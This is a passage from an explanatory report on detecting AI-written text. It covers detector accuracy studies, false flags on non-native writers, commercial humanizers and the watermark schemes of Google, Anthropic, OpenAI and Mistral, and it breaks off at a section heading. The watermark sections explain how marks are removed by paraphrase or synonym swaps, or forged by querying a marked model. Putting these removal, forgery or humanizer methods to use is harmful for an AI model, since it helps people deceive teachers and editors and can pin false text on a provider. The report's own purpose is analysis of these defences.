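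This is also correct, but it only works for someone who has 101 essays and knows they share a source. That is realistic for a website that posts a hundred articles a week or for a bot's account, but not for a teacher with one essay. A longer essay also adds evidence, though less neatly, because its sentences aren't independent of one another. Schnell notes that extra text can't make the best possible detector worse but may not help much. The practical effect is clearest in very short texts. All three commercial detectors that Jabarian and Imas tested lost accuracy on passages of fewer than 50 words, according to Chicago Booth's summary of their study. If someone manages to make AI text follow exactly the same distribution as human text, TV is 0 and having more essays doesn't help.

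So the two results are compatible, and how far apart human and AI writing are is an empirical question. A detector's detection rate can't exceed its false positive rate by more than TV, so the gap between the two rates in a test is a lower bound on TV for the texts in that test, within sampling error.

### Text straight from a chatbot

In the summer of 2026, the research group Epoch AI tested three commercial detectors on human and AI text. The human text consisted of 495 passages of about 500 words each, written before 2022 by 99 established bloggers, fiction writers and scientists. The AI text came from three leading models of the time, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model wrote one set of passages from short requests such as "Write a short story about a lost dog" and another in the style of particular authors.

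| Passages | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human, wrongly flagged | 0 of 495 | 0 of 495 | 19 of 495 |
| AI, short request, missed | 0 of 297 | 2 of 297 | 1 of 297 |
| AI, imitating an author, missed | 30 of 297 | 32 of 297 | 53 of 297 |

Pangram detected all the AI text generated from short requests and flagged no human writing as AI, so the total variation distance between the two must be close to 1. Arguments from 2023 that detection was mathematically hopeless were wrong about this case.

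A detector that made no errors on these 495 passages could still have a small error rate. If it wrongly flagged 0.6% of such passages, it would have about a 5% chance of making no errors on 495, and at a university that checks 50,000 honest essays a year, it would wrongly flag 300. The evidence is a little weaker than this calculation suggests, because each author supplied several passages. The detectors may also have been trained on work by well-known writers. Of Originality.ai's 19 false alarms, 16 were on fiction.

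Pangram's own figures are much lower. The company released Pangram 4 with a technical report in July 2026. According to The Decoder's *Pangram says its new AI text detector makes only one mistake* (2026), the main results are a false positive rate of 0.0041%, or about one document in 24,000, and a detection rate of 99.66%. Kharisma (2026), in *Pangram 4 review*, points out that these rates apply to longer English texts in complete sentences. The company reports that Pangram 4 misses 5.3% of AI text in Urdu and 3.2% in Persian. It doesn't recommend the detector for texts under 50 words, code, technical manuals or writing that follows a template.

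Outside researchers have since confirmed most of this for English. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) ran Pangram 4 on 20,100 web pages from a control period that should contain almost no AI writing, and it flagged two. That rate, 0.01%, is more than twice the company's, but two pages are too few to show a real difference. Pangram 4 caught only 71% of AI text in other languages. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) tested version 4.1 and found a false positive rate of 0.00% and a detection rate of 96.7% for fully AI-written documents. When a person had written up ideas that came from an AI, Pangram classified the prose correctly 96% of the time. Its classification evidently depends on who chose the words, as it should for a detector of this kind, so a student who gets every argument from a chatbot but writes the essay without one will usually pass.

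Results for unedited text can still get worse overnight when a new model comes out, just as quickly as Microsoft's spam filters went out of date. Shortly after the release of GPT-5.4 in March 2026, *Hitting a Moving Target* had several models write their own versions of 100 scientific abstracts from 2010. Pangram 3.2 classified all the human abstracts correctly, but it also classified 66% of GPT-5.4's as fully human, although nobody had tried to disguise them. Pangram acknowledged that text from the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models was passing as human and released version 3.3 to fix the problem. By May, retests showed a large improvement, but for some weeks a student using the newest model had a good chance of cheating undetected without knowing it.

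The choice of detector can matter even more than the choice of model. University of Florida's *Watching the detectors* (2026) describes a study that Layton, Traynor and colleagues presented at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy. They took about 6,000 papers submitted to security conferences before ChatGPT existed, had language models write a clone of each, and ran everything through the five most popular commercial detectors. False positive rates ranged from 0.05% to 68.6%, and the share of AI papers missed ranged from 0.3% to 99.6%. Two detectors did well, but the university doesn't name any of the five. The Authors Guild tested detectors on articles published years before such AI existed and named the worst one it found, Sidekicker.ai, which rated every article at least 71% AI-written.

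Traynor concluded that detectors are unsuitable for decisions about people's careers and that nobody has the tools to measure how much academic work AI writes. The second conclusion seems too strong. A detector with a known, very low error rate on older papers can usefully estimate the share of newer ones that contain AI text, as Barracuda's researchers did for spam, even if it can't show whether a particular author used AI. The estimate will miss disguised AI text, so it is best read as a minimum.

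### Writers using a second language

The best-known finding against detectors is that they often mistake the work of non-native English writers for AI text. In 2023 Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 essays that non-native speakers had written for TOEFL, an English test. As Schnell recounts, the detectors wrongly flagged 61.3% of them on average. Of the 91 essays, 89 were flagged by at least one detector and 18 by all seven. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the essays' vocabulary, the false positive rate fell to 11.6%.

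Perplexity explains much of this. Someone with a smaller vocabulary chooses common words and familiar constructions, to which a language model assigns high probability. The finding applies to detectors that relied on perplexity, directly or indirectly. Jiang and colleagues trained detectors on essays written for the GRE, an American graduate admissions test, and got near-perfect results with no disadvantage for non-native writers. But their task was easier because the test essays closely resembled the training essays.

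A much larger study followed in 2026. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, used 135,389 academic manuscripts by non-native writers, each in two versions, before and after a professional editor had corrected it. One of the three researchers works for the editing company. They ran 13 freely available detectors on the documents from before ChatGPT, all of which people must have written:

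| Detector | Wrongly flagged before editing | Wrongly flagged after editing |
|---|---|---|
| GLTR | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| OpenAI's GPT-2 detector | 93.1% | 93.9% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 25.2% | 31.6% |
| MAGE (trained) | 16.7% | 7.6% |
| Binoculars | 0.0% | 0.1% |

An editor's corrections removed many of these errors only for MAGE, so non-native English was probably not their main cause. The first two detectors flagged nearly every document both before and after editing, which suggests that they react to academic prose in general or that their standard thresholds are wrong for it. Fast-DetectGPT, a quicker relative of DetectGPT, flagged more documents after a native speaker had improved them. Binoculars did very well even though it also measures predictability. Dividing by the expected surprise apparently removes most of the penalty for plain English. Park and colleagues did not test any commercial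 detectors.

Most of the figures for those come from the sellers. Pangram reports a false positive rate of 0.032% on non-native English, compared with about 0.01% overall. It also tested its detector on essays that Turnitin had used in a public evaluation. Among texts of at least 300 words, Turnitin wrongly flagged 1.4% of non-native essays and 1.3% of native ones, while Pangram flagged 0.02% of the non-native essays and none of the native ones. The gap between the two groups is small for both detectors, and the rates are far below the 61% that Liang and colleagues found for non-native essays. But Pangram chose the data, and it listed fewer false positives on non-native English among the improvements in version 3.3, released in May (Pangram, 2026), so earlier versions must have made more of these errors.

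The question came up again in October 2026, after a writer in *The Atlantic* argued that AI had written the story that won the Caine Prize, an award for African fiction. Some people objected that detectors mistake careful, formal African English for AI. *Pangram works, please stop committing fraud* (Whitcomb, 2026) reports a blogger's test of 150 articles that the *Pan African Review* had published before 2024. Pangram flagged none of them, but flags began to appear in articles from 2024 and then rose steeply. That rise is hard to explain by a style the magazine had always had. The test was informal, and Pangram may have trained on the older articles, but the results are still some evidence against the idea that the best current detectors flag English as AI just because it is formal.

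The evidence suggests that the bias reported in 2023 was real and came mostly from crude measures of predictability. The best trained detectors seem to have removed most of it. Students who are still learning English have the most to lose, but no independent test has measured how the commercial products perform on their ordinary essays.

### Human drafts that AI has edited

Many people write a draft themselves and ask a chatbot to improve it. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii et al., 2026) tested how detectors classify such text, using 642 abstracts of published papers in chemistry, computer science, political science and theology. Of these, 306 dated from 2013 to 2015 and the rest from 2023 to 2025. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, polished each abstract and wrote a new one from the text of the article. The researchers then ran all the versions through a humanizer,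 a tool that rewrites AI text so that detectors classify it as human.

| Share flagged as AI | Pangram 3.2, 2013–15 | Pangram 3.2, 2023–25 | GPTZero, 2013–15 | GPTZero, 2023–25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 0% | 14.9% | 0% | 8.9% |
| Polished by AI | 64.4% | 80.1% | 37.6% | 48.5% |
| Written by AI from the article | 97.4% | 97.3% | 84.3% | 85.1% |
| AI versions after the humanizer | 1.5% | 3.4% | 4.0% | 3.9% |

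Karr and colleagues treat the second row as the risk to honest users, and conclude that someone who openly uses AI to tidy their prose is more likely to get into trouble than someone who has AI write everything and then hides it. That is true for these two detectors and this humanizer. But to produce the "polished" texts, the researchers asked Gemini for better prose that read more like a person's, told it to change at least something, and did not limit it to correcting grammar. Many of the results probably contained more of Gemini's wording than the writer's. A flag on such a text is accurate about the wording, but it doesn't prove that the writer didn't do the work.

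The top row also needs care. The detectors flagged none of the older abstracts but up to 15% of the recent ones, and most of those flagged were probably written with help from AI. Pangram flagged 2.1% of recent chemistry abstracts and 26.6% of recent theology abstracts. Karr and colleagues associate higher scores with long, academic words and advise teachers to expect more flags outside the sciences. But the detectors flagged none of the older theology abstracts, which presumably had just as many long words. It seems more likely that theologians had more help from AI, perhaps with translation.

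Likelihood-based detectors make the opposite error. Wang and colleagues cite a benchmark on which Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT caught 91% to 94% of text that AI had written from scratch, at a false positive rate of 1%, but only 15% to 31% of human text that AI had rewritten. A school that bans AI would count the undetected rewrites as misses, while one that allows AI editing might prefer that they not be flagged.

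A verdict with more than two categories could help. The company says Pangram 4 can distinguish human text lightly polished by AI from AI-generated text, which would be an improvement if the claim holds up. Writers still won't always agree with the result. Ronacher observes that Pangram often labels posts 100% AI when the people who wrote them, using a language model as an assistant, don't feel that they are.

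### People who try to avoid detection

Even slight efforts at disguise help AI text evade detectors. In Epoch AI's test, models imitated an author's style after seeing five passages, and detectors missed the imitations in 115 of 891 verdicts, or about 13%. Depending on the detector, the miss rate was 1% to 5% for fiction and 24% to 29% for scientific writing. Pangram missed 16 of the 33 scientific passages in which Gemini imitated an author. Scientists write to a common pattern, which may leave fewer personal habits for a detector to pick up. Still, Pangram caught about 90% of all the imitations without wrongly flagging any human writing, so imitation reduced the difference between human and AI writing but didn't come close to removing it.

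The detectors became much less reliable when Layton, Traynor and colleagues tested them on AI-written papers with a more elaborate vocabulary. The university describes the detectors as "basically useless" on these versions. Similarly, Liang and colleagues found in 2023 that richer vocabulary made human essays look more human to detectors. The university's account leaves out the new error rates and how much worse the two better detectors did, so the result is hard to compare with Epoch AI's 13%.

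Humanizers reduced detection the most. In Karr and colleagues' study, Pangram missed 13% to 19% of the AI versions of the abstracts, and GPTZero missed 38% to 44%. After the researchers applied a humanizer, both detectors missed at least 96%. The study used only one humanizer, Undetectable AI, and didn't check whether the abstracts still meant the same thing.

Pangram does not seem to have answered the Florida study directly. Addressing humanizers in general, it says it has internal models that detect humanized text almost perfectly, but doesn't release them because they also flag more human writing. It adds that most of the humanized text it misses is so garbled that anyone can see something is wrong. Withholding those models reflects the usual trade-off between detection rate and false positives. The choice is probably right for a detector that schools use to accuse students, but protecting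 honest writers this way also helps people who use humanizers avoid detection.

The company claims that Pangram 4 largely avoids the trade-off and catches 98.83% of text from 13 common humanizers, compared with the 2% to 3% that Karr and colleagues reported for version 3.2. Some of the difference must come from the newer detector and some from the choice of humanizers, and a company can train on the output of the same tools it uses for testing. No outside test of Pangram 4 covers humanizers, so the claim has not yet been independently checked.

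### The market for humanizers

Humanizers are now an ordinary consumer product, and public leaderboards rank 11 to 14 of them every month by how often their output passes as human. *DoPE* (2026) notes that several detector companies also sell humanizers, which lets them earn money from both sides. The spam trade had no close equivalent to this arrangement.

Humanizers vary widely in quality. Wang and colleagues analysed the October 2026 results of one leaderboard, in which 11 commercial tools rewrote the same 33 AI texts and seven commercial detectors scored the output. The detectors' average estimate of the probability that a text was human-written ranged from 13% for the weakest tool to 96% for the strongest. The weakest was Undetectable AI, the same brand that had got at least 96% of its text past Pangram and GPTZero in Karr and colleagues' study. The two studies used different texts and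 detectors, and perhaps different settings, so this isn't a clean before-and-after comparison. But detector companies may have concentrated on Undetectable AI because it is one of the best-known humanizers, and caught up with it. Subscribers can't know whether a tool will still work next month, or whether their university uses one of the seven detectors tested.

Humanized text also tends to be less accurate. Wang and colleagues checked whether numbers, names and quoted phrases survived the rewriting, and every tool changed or dropped at least one in 35% to 65% of the documents that contained any. Much of this was harmless rewording of phrases that happened to be in quotation marks. For names and numbers alone, the range was 11% to 58%. The tools that evaded detection best did not clearly make more such errors than the others. Even when a humanizer evades detection, a wrong date may lose a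 student a mark or two, or lead an editor to look more closely at a journalist's or researcher's work. Users can avoid these errors by checking every fact against the original, but that takes up much of the time that AI saved.

How well detectors work outside the laboratory depends on how many people use humanizers. Suppose 100 students hand in AI essays. Ninety paste the text in unchanged, and 10 use a humanizer that always succeeds. A detector that catches all unchanged AI text then catches 90% of the cheats. If half the students use the humanizer, it catches 50%, although neither tool has changed. A researcher who tests the detector only on unchanged essays will report that it is nearly perfect, while one who tests it only on humanized essays will report that it is useless. Since people buy humanizers mainly because someone is checking, detection rates will probably fall furthest where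 the penalties are heaviest.

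## Watermarks for AI-written text, 2022 to 2026

Detectors such as Pangram look for patterns that a model produces unintentionally. The company that runs the model can also add a deliberate pattern, called a watermark, and check for it later with a secret key. By December 2026, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI had all begun watermarking text in at least some of their products. A watermark is fairly easy to find in a few hundred words copied straight from a chatbot, but rewording can remove it. So far, only approved organisations can check for these watermarks.

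### Randomness from a secret key

Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then at OpenAI, proposed the best-known scheme in 2022. It keeps the model's probabilities the same and changes only the source of the randomness used to draw each token. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) compares this to playing Monopoly with the digits of pi instead of a die. The moves seem just as random to the players, but someone with a record of the game can later check it against pi.

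Lattimore (2026), in *Refined Detection for Gumbel Watermarking*, describes the scheme, which works as follows:

1. The software combines the secret key with the last few tokens, say three, and uses the result to generate a number between 0 and 1 for every token in the vocabulary. The same key and the same three tokens always give the same numbers.
2. It raises each token's number to the power 1/*p*, where *p* is the token's probability, and picks the token with the highest result.
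3. To check a text later, a detector uses the key to regenerate the numbers and looks up the one for each token in the text. It doesn't need the model.

Suppose the text so far is "The soup was too", and only four words can follow:

| Word | Probability | Number from the key | Number to the power 1/*p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| hot | 1/2 | 0.6 | 0.36 |
| salty | 1/4 | 0.9 | 0.66 |
| cold | 1/8 | 0.7 | 0.06 |
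| bland | 1/8 | 0.2 | under 0.01 |

The software picks "salty". Different preceding words or a different key would change the numbers, and on average the software would pick "salty" exactly a quarter of the time. Researchers call a scheme with this property distortion-free.

Words with high numbers are more likely to win, so marked text contains more of them than chance would produce. Aaronson's detector scores each token −ln(1 − *U*), where *U* is the token's number, and adds up the scores. "Salty" scores 2.3. The average score in unmarked text is 1, so 200 tokens should total about 200, and only 1% of such texts would total more than about 234. This false positive rate is calculated rather than measured on samples of human writing, so it should be the same for native speakers and people writing in a second language, as long as the detector counts repeated phrases only once.

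Marked text exceeds the average by more when the model had more choice. A choice between two equally likely words scores 1.5 on average, but a choice where one word has a probability of 99% averages only about 1.05. A text with 200 choices of the first kind would total around 300, almost certainly over the threshold. With 200 of the second kind, the total would be around 210, and the detector would usually miss it.

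Mathematics and code therefore carry little watermark signal. After "2 + 2 =", there is normally only one acceptable token. Facts also limit the choice of words. In Anthropic's example, a sentence that names Newton's *Principia* has to continue with "Mathematica". Comments in code leave more freedom than the code around them. The usual measure of this freedom is entropy, which is 0 when one token is certain and rises as more tokens become likely. Aaronson proved that his test works once a text is long enough, but halving the average entropy quadruples the required length. Lattimore's more efficient test needs less text, but no distortion-free scheme can mark text with zero entropy.

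Another drawback of the scheme is that the key determines every choice, so the same request always produces the same answer and the model can get stuck repeating a phrase. *TextSeal* (Sander, Chang and colleagues, 2026), a project at Meta, reduces the problem by switching at random between two keys.

### Green lists and a worked test

Kirchenbauer and colleagues published a different scheme in 2023. Before each token, the software uses a key and the preceding tokens to divide the vocabulary at random into a green half and a red half, then makes the green tokens more likely. Suppose "grey" and "overcast" each have a 50% chance and only "grey" is green. If the software triples the weight of green tokens, "grey" gets a 75% chance. If a red word has a 99% chance, tripling the weight of the other 1% only lowers that to about 97%, so the model will still usually choose the red word. The scheme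 isn't distortion-free, because it changes the model's probabilities.

To test a text, the detector counts the green tokens. About half the tokens in unmarked text should be green. For *G* green tokens out of *n*, the number of standard deviations above that expectation is

*z* = (*G* − *n*/2) / (√*n*/2)

If 130 of 200 tokens are green, *z* is 30/7.07, or about 4.2. Fewer than one unmarked text in 50,000 would score that high. *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content* (Puccetti, 2026), a study for the European Commission, gives an example in which a model continued a passage about turtles. The watermarked continuation had 72 green tokens out of 100, for a *z* of 4.4, while the unmarked one had 51 out of 91, for a *z* of 1.15.

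If someone replaces 40% of the 200 tokens at random, about half of the 80 new tokens will be green, which gives 40. The remaining 120 are still 65% green, which gives 78. The total is 118, and *z* falls to about 2.5. That still exceeds the threshold for a 1% false positive rate, which is about 2.3, but not the threshold of 4 in Puccetti's example.

The real fall is larger, because a token's colour also depends on the tokens before it. If the colour depends on one previous token, an original token is certain to keep its colour only if the previous one survives too. The chance that both survive is 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%.

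| What determines a token's colour | Tokens sure to keep their colour | *z* after the edits |
|---|---|---|
| The token alone | 60% | 2.5 |
| The token and the previous one | 36% | 1.5 |
| The token and the previous four | 8% | 0.3 |

Kirchenbauer and colleagues recommended a context of four tokens. A watermark with a shorter context withstands editing better, but its lists are easier for an outsider to work out. With a single fixed list, an attacker could look for words that the model uses unusually often. Real rewording often damages the watermark less than this calculation suggests because it tends to leave whole phrases intact. In a follow-up study, Kirchenbauer and colleagues found that paraphrases often kept passages long enough to carry the watermark.

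### SynthID-Text and textGrain

Google DeepMind published SynthID-Text in *Nature* in 2024. It also uses green and red lists, but it chooses each word through a knockout tournament. The software draws, say, eight candidates at random according to the model's probabilities, so a likely word may appear several times. It pairs them off, and a candidate that is green on the first list beats one that is red, with ties settled at random. The four winners are paired again using a second list, and the last two using a third.

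If the two candidates in a pair are different words, the winner is red only when both are red, so it is green 75% of the time, compared with 50% in ordinary text. If one word has a 99% probability, all eight candidates will be that word 92% of the time, and in those cases the tournament changes nothing. SynthID-Text is distortion-free because, averaged over all possible keys, no word becomes more or less likely. The same request can still produce different answers because the candidates are random.

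Google tested whether watermarking affects quality by giving some Gemini users watermarked answers. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings didn't differ significantly between watermarked and unwatermarked answers. Sander and colleagues also found no perceptible difference with their own scheme in 6,000 comparisons across five languages. So people probably wouldn't notice a well-designed watermark.

OpenAI's scheme, textGrain, followed in October 2026. Its first author, Xiang Li, explained it to a Chinese science newspaper with the sentence "The weather today is very ___" (樊, 2026, *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”*). Suppose the model gives "warm" and "cold" a 50% chance each. Half of the possible keys raise the chance of "warm" to 70%, and the other half lower it to 30%. Averaged over all keys, each word still has a 50% chance, but any one key creates a slight preference that a detector can look for.

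An entropy budget controls the strength of that preference. If the watermark shifts a 50/50 choice to 70/30, the entropy falls from 1 bit to 0.88 bits, so the watermark has used 12% of the available entropy. Aaronson's scheme uses all of it, because no choice is random once the key is fixed. OpenAI can set the budget directly, and its tests on GPT-6 Astra found no meaningful loss of performance.

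The smaller influence on word choice makes OpenAI's textGrain watermark harder to detect. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026), in *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*, studied very long texts of *n* tokens. They assumed that editing leaves the mark on a share of the tokens that shrinks like *n*⁻ᵖ, while the model's uncertainty about each token shrinks like *n*⁻ᑫ. A larger *p* means heavier editing, and a larger *q* means more predictable text. Some test can detect Aaronson's watermark if 2*p* + *q* is less than 1, but detecting textGrain in its basic form requires *p* + *q* to be less than 1/2. If *p* = 0.2 and *q* = 0.4, then 2*p* + *q* is 0.8 and *p* + *q* is 0.6, so a detector can find Aaronson's watermark but not textGrain.

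If *q* is 0, the two conditions are the same, so textGrain is at a disadvantage only when the text is also predictable. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee attribute this disadvantage to details of textGrain's construction, because they designed another scheme that preserved as much randomness and remained detectable. Their result applies as texts become very long, so it can't predict the detection rate for a particular essay.

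### Detection rates before and after editing

OpenAI published its own test results with textGrain, all measured at a target false positive rate of 1%. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, and 樊 report these results.

| Text | Editing | Watermark detected |
|---|---|---|
| Psychology, 200 tokens (about 150 words) | None | About 80% |
| Psychology, 400 tokens (about 300 words) | None | About 95% |
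| Editing test, 400 tokens | None | 92% |
| Editing test, 400 tokens | Synonyms for 10% of words | 66% |
| Editing test, 400 tokens | Synonyms for 25% of words | 17% |

Rates for mathematics were substantially lower. Li also warned that settings chosen for English would need adjusting for Chinese.

Replacing a quarter of the words lowers detection so much because each change also disturbs the marks on the words after it. If each token's mark depended on the two tokens before it, the reasoning from the green-list example would predict detection rates of about 65% and 23% after the two amounts of editing, close to the rates OpenAI measured.

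Even on unedited English, watermarks have done worse than the best detectors that work without a key. The watermark's advantage is that its false positive rate doesn't depend on whether the detector was trained on similar writing or on which models were released recently.

Mistral, a French AI company, reported better results on 2 December 2026. In its paper *Keyrings and TextOrca*, the detector identified 91% to 95% of marked 256-token outputs at a target false positive rate of 0.1%, a tenth of OpenAI's target. The scheme is a version of Aaronson's that picks one of several hidden sets of keys for each request, so repeated requests get different answers. When Mistral set the schemes to reduce the variety of answers by similar amounts, its own did better than SynthID-Text, textGrain and Meta's *TextSeal2* (2026). Mistral ran these tests on its own product, and the headline figures are for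 unedited outputs. The improvement on short texts is still useful, because detectors normally miss more marked text when the passage is shorter or the threshold is stricter.

Mixing marked text with other writing also weakens the signal. Suppose the 200-token passage with 130 green tokens is part of an otherwise human-written 2,000-token essay. The whole essay has about 1,030 green tokens, and *z* is only 1.3. Sander and colleagues therefore search for marked passages within a document instead of relying on one total. Their detector still found such passages with confidence when other text had diluted them tenfold.

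A detected watermark shows that a model chose many of the words, which isn't always what the reader wants to know. If a student writes an essay in Spanish and asks Claude to translate it, Claude chooses every English word and the whole translation carries the mark. If the student writes in English and asks Claude only to correct the grammar, only the few words Claude changed can carry the mark, and those are probably too few for it to be detected.

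### Whether any watermark can resist removal

*Watermarks in the Sand*, a 2024 paper by Zhang and colleagues, proves that a sufficiently capable attacker can remove any watermark without making the text noticeably worse. Puccetti explains that the proof assumes the attacker can judge whether an altered text is still as good as the original and can make small changes that often preserve its quality. The proof also requires that such changes, repeated often enough, can turn one good answer into almost any other.

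The attacker repeatedly makes a small random change to the text, keeping it only if the text is still good enough. If each successful change replaces a random 2% of the text, less than 2% of the original is left after 200 of them. By then the text is close to a random choice from all the good answers to the same request. A detector with a low false positive rate can flag very few of those answers, so it almost certainly won't flag this one. The attacker doesn't need to know the key, or even which watermarking scheme the company uses.

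For ordinary prose, the first assumption seems realistic, because a person can read the new version or ask another chatbot to compare it with the original. The second is less realistic for computer programs and mathematical proofs, where most random changes break something, but watermarks are also weakest in these texts.

Christ, Gunn and colleagues show in *Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models* that an attacker with limited knowledge of good writing can remove their watermark only by making the model's writing worse. They accept that nobody can stop an attacker who knows enough about good writing to train an unmarked model, since that attacker wouldn't need to remove a watermark.

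The theorem rules out a watermark that works against everyone, but a weaker one may still be useful. Removing a watermark takes some effort, and many people who paste text from a chatbot won't bother. Li similarly described textGrain's practical role as a defence mainly against people who copy AI text without changing it. OpenAI's own figures suggest that people who do want to remove a watermark need far less effort than Zhang and colleagues' attack requires. Sebastian Raschka, a machine-learning researcher, points out that having another model rephrase the text would remove the watermark, but might also make the text worse because nobody without the key knows which words to change.

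### Forged watermarks and secret detectors

A watermark that survives editing also survives edits that change the meaning. Suppose a chatbot writes a watermarked 200-token note that includes the advice "do not take this with alcohol", and someone deletes "not". This lowers *z* by only about 0.1, so a detector would still attribute the dangerous advice to the chatbot's maker. A watermark that broke with any change would prevent this misuse, but anyone could remove it by changing a comma. Puccetti found this trade-off throughout the field, and no method in the study met all the requirements of European law.

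An attacker may also be able to forge a watermark. Jovanović and colleagues showed in 2024 that someone who sends a watermarked model enough requests can learn much of the watermark's pattern from the answers, then use it to write new text that tests positive or to remove the mark more efficiently. Forgery could make a human-written article look AI-written, so a positive result isn't proof of AI authorship even when the false positive rate is tiny.

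These risks are a reason to keep detectors secret. In the schemes that companies use, the detector needs the same key as the generator, so anyone with the key could add the watermark to any text. A public web page that ran the detector without revealing the key would still help people remove watermarks. They could submit a text and keep changing words until the detector no longer found the watermark, much as spammers tested messages on Hotmail accounts they had opened. Li gave this as a reason for not making OpenAI's detector public.

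Researchers have proposed schemes with separate keys for marking and checking. One by Fairoze and colleagues hides a digital signature in the text that only the provider can create but anyone can verify. Public checking would help teachers and editors more than any other change. But the signature must survive well enough to be read, so such schemes are unlikely to avoid the trade-off between resisting forgery and resisting removal.

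### Open-weight models

The watermarks described so far come from the code that picks each token, not from the model itself. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can replace that code with an ordinary random draw and lose no quality.

A more durable mark would have to be in the model's parameters. Christ and colleagues add a small random amount to the value that the model's last layer uses for each token, so the model might write "overcast" slightly more often and "grey" slightly less. The list of these amounts is the key, and the detector adds up the amounts for all the different tokens in a text. An attacker who doesn't know the original values can't simply reverse the changes, so removing the mark requires altering the model much more than its developer did.

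In tests on two open-weight models from 2022, about 300 tokens were enough to detect the mark reliably. The strongest attack lowered the detection rate to 50% only by reducing the quality score to 0 out of 100. But the models were small by today's standards, and the proof for detecting the mark in text covers only attackers who change the last layer. Puccetti notes that further training can remove marks of this general kind, although it needs powerful hardware. People can also keep using the unmarked models they have already downloaded.

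A model trained on another company's watermarked output may learn the watermark's pattern. Sander and colleagues present this as a way for companies to find out who has copied their models without permission, which gives them a commercial reason to watermark text. Because the pattern can carry over, a positive result might sometimes come from a copy of the model instead of the original.

### Why deployment took four years

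In August 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had a working watermark for ChatGPT but hadn't released it. In a company survey, nearly 30% of users had said they would use ChatGPT less if it marked its text and a rival didn't. OpenAI also worried about people getting around the watermark and about its effect on non-English writers, according to BTW Media's *OpenAI’s text watermarking method for detecting AI-generated text*.

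The survey shows why a company might not want to be the first to add a watermark. The company risks losing customers, while the benefits go mostly to teachers, editors and other readers.

European law reduced that disadvantage by giving every provider in the EU market the same duty. Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires providers to ensure that AI output is "marked in a machine-readable format and detectable as artificially generated or manipulated". Their methods must be effective, reliable, robust and compatible with one another as far as is technically feasible. The duty doesn't cover AI that only helps with standard editing or doesn't substantially change what the user supplied, though Puccetti notes that the law doesn't define such help. The duty took effect on 2 August 2026, with a transition period for systems already on the market.

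A voluntary Code of Practice explains how to comply. Anthropic reports that about 190 organisations had signed it by the end of July 2026. Information Age's *Anthropic’s Claude to watermark AI-generated text* names Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories and mentions an exception for very short texts.

Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* and OpenAI's announcement describe quite different ways of meeting the same requirement:

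| Provider | Method | Where text carries the watermark | Who may use the text detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | SynthID-Text | Gemini | People accepted from a waiting list, as of August 2025 |
| Anthropic | A version of SynthID-Text | Supported Claude models worldwide, including through cloud companies | Eligible organisations such as regulators, media, researchers and educational bodies, and some business customers |
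| OpenAI | textGrain | ChatGPT and Codex for eligible EU users; elsewhere only if a business customer turns it on | Approved researchers and expert organisations |

Mistral designed Keyrings to work with the shortcuts that commercial services use to generate text faster, so it is meant for products too.

Anthropic marks text worldwide because it doesn't yet have a durable way to limit the watermark to one region. OpenAI chose not to watermark text worldwide by default at launch so that it could first learn from use in Europe. An essay that an American student copies from a new Claude model will therefore usually be marked, while one copied from ChatGPT won't be. Six older Claude models may not mark text reliably if a developer changes settings such as temperature.

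Each provider's detector can find only that company's watermark, so someone who wants to know whether any chatbot wrote a text has to check with every provider. If ten providers each had a false positive rate of 1%, nearly 10% of human-written texts would test positive for at least one of them. Lowering each rate to 0.1% would reduce this to about 1%. Puccetti suggests a central service that would pass each text to all the participating companies. This would be much more convenient than applying to ten companies separately, but it would need very strict thresholds.

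Other governments have less demanding rules for marking AI-written text. 樊 reports that China requires a visible label where people might mistake synthetic content for the real thing, and a hidden label in the file's metadata that identifies the provider. Neither label depends on a pattern in the words. California's AI Transparency Act requires large providers to mark images, video and audio, but not text.

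### Signed files and stored copies

A company can also attach a signed record to a file. The main standard for this, which camera makers also use, is C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. The record includes a hash of the file's contents and a digital signature, much as DKIM signs an email. Anyone can check which company issued the record and whether the file has changed since, but only that company can sign a new one, so forging a record is very hard. Anthropic adds C2PA records to supported files that Claude creates, such as PNG and JPEG images, and offers a free public checker.

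Harvard Library Innovation Lab's *Provenance in the Age of Generative AI* (2023) argued that AI companies should provide signed records for chatbot text as well, since anyone can fake a screenshot of a conversation. A signature would let a user prove that a chatbot had given a particular answer. It is much less useful for catching someone who wants to hide that they used a chatbot, because copying the text out of the file leaves the record behind. Hidden characters can carry a record in plain text, but a simple program can delete them.

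Using both methods covers more cases, since a watermark survives copying and a signed record is hard to forge. It doesn't prevent the attack on the medical note, because the attacker can discard the signed record, delete "not", and leave a watermark that still points to the provider. Such differences help explain why OpenAI lets the public check images and audio but not text. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) describes its public tools, and its *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026) calls text watermarking and detection early technologies with significant limitations.

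Providers could also store everything their models write and search it for passages similar to the text in question. A search that compares meanings can find a match even after a paraphrase has removed a watermark. Krishna and colleagues tested this in 2023 with 15 million stored outputs and detected 80% to 97% of paraphrased texts, with a false positive rate of 1%. Watermark detection usually does much worse after heavy rewording. However, this method requires the provider to keep the answers it gives users, including private ones, for as long as anyone might want to check them, and it can't find text from a model that someone runs on their own computer.

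A match in the log doesn't show who wrote the text, either. If a student asks a chatbot to correct the spelling in an essay, the provider's log will contain a nearly identical copy, even though the student wrote almost every word.

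## How schools, journals and other recipients of text have responded, 2023 to 2026

Employers, editors and teachers have long inferred things about writers that their texts don't state. A careful cover letter suggested that the applicant wanted the job and understood it, because writing one took time. After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, anyone could produce such a letter in seconds, so recipients needed other ways to decide what deserved their attention.

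### What a cover letter used to prove

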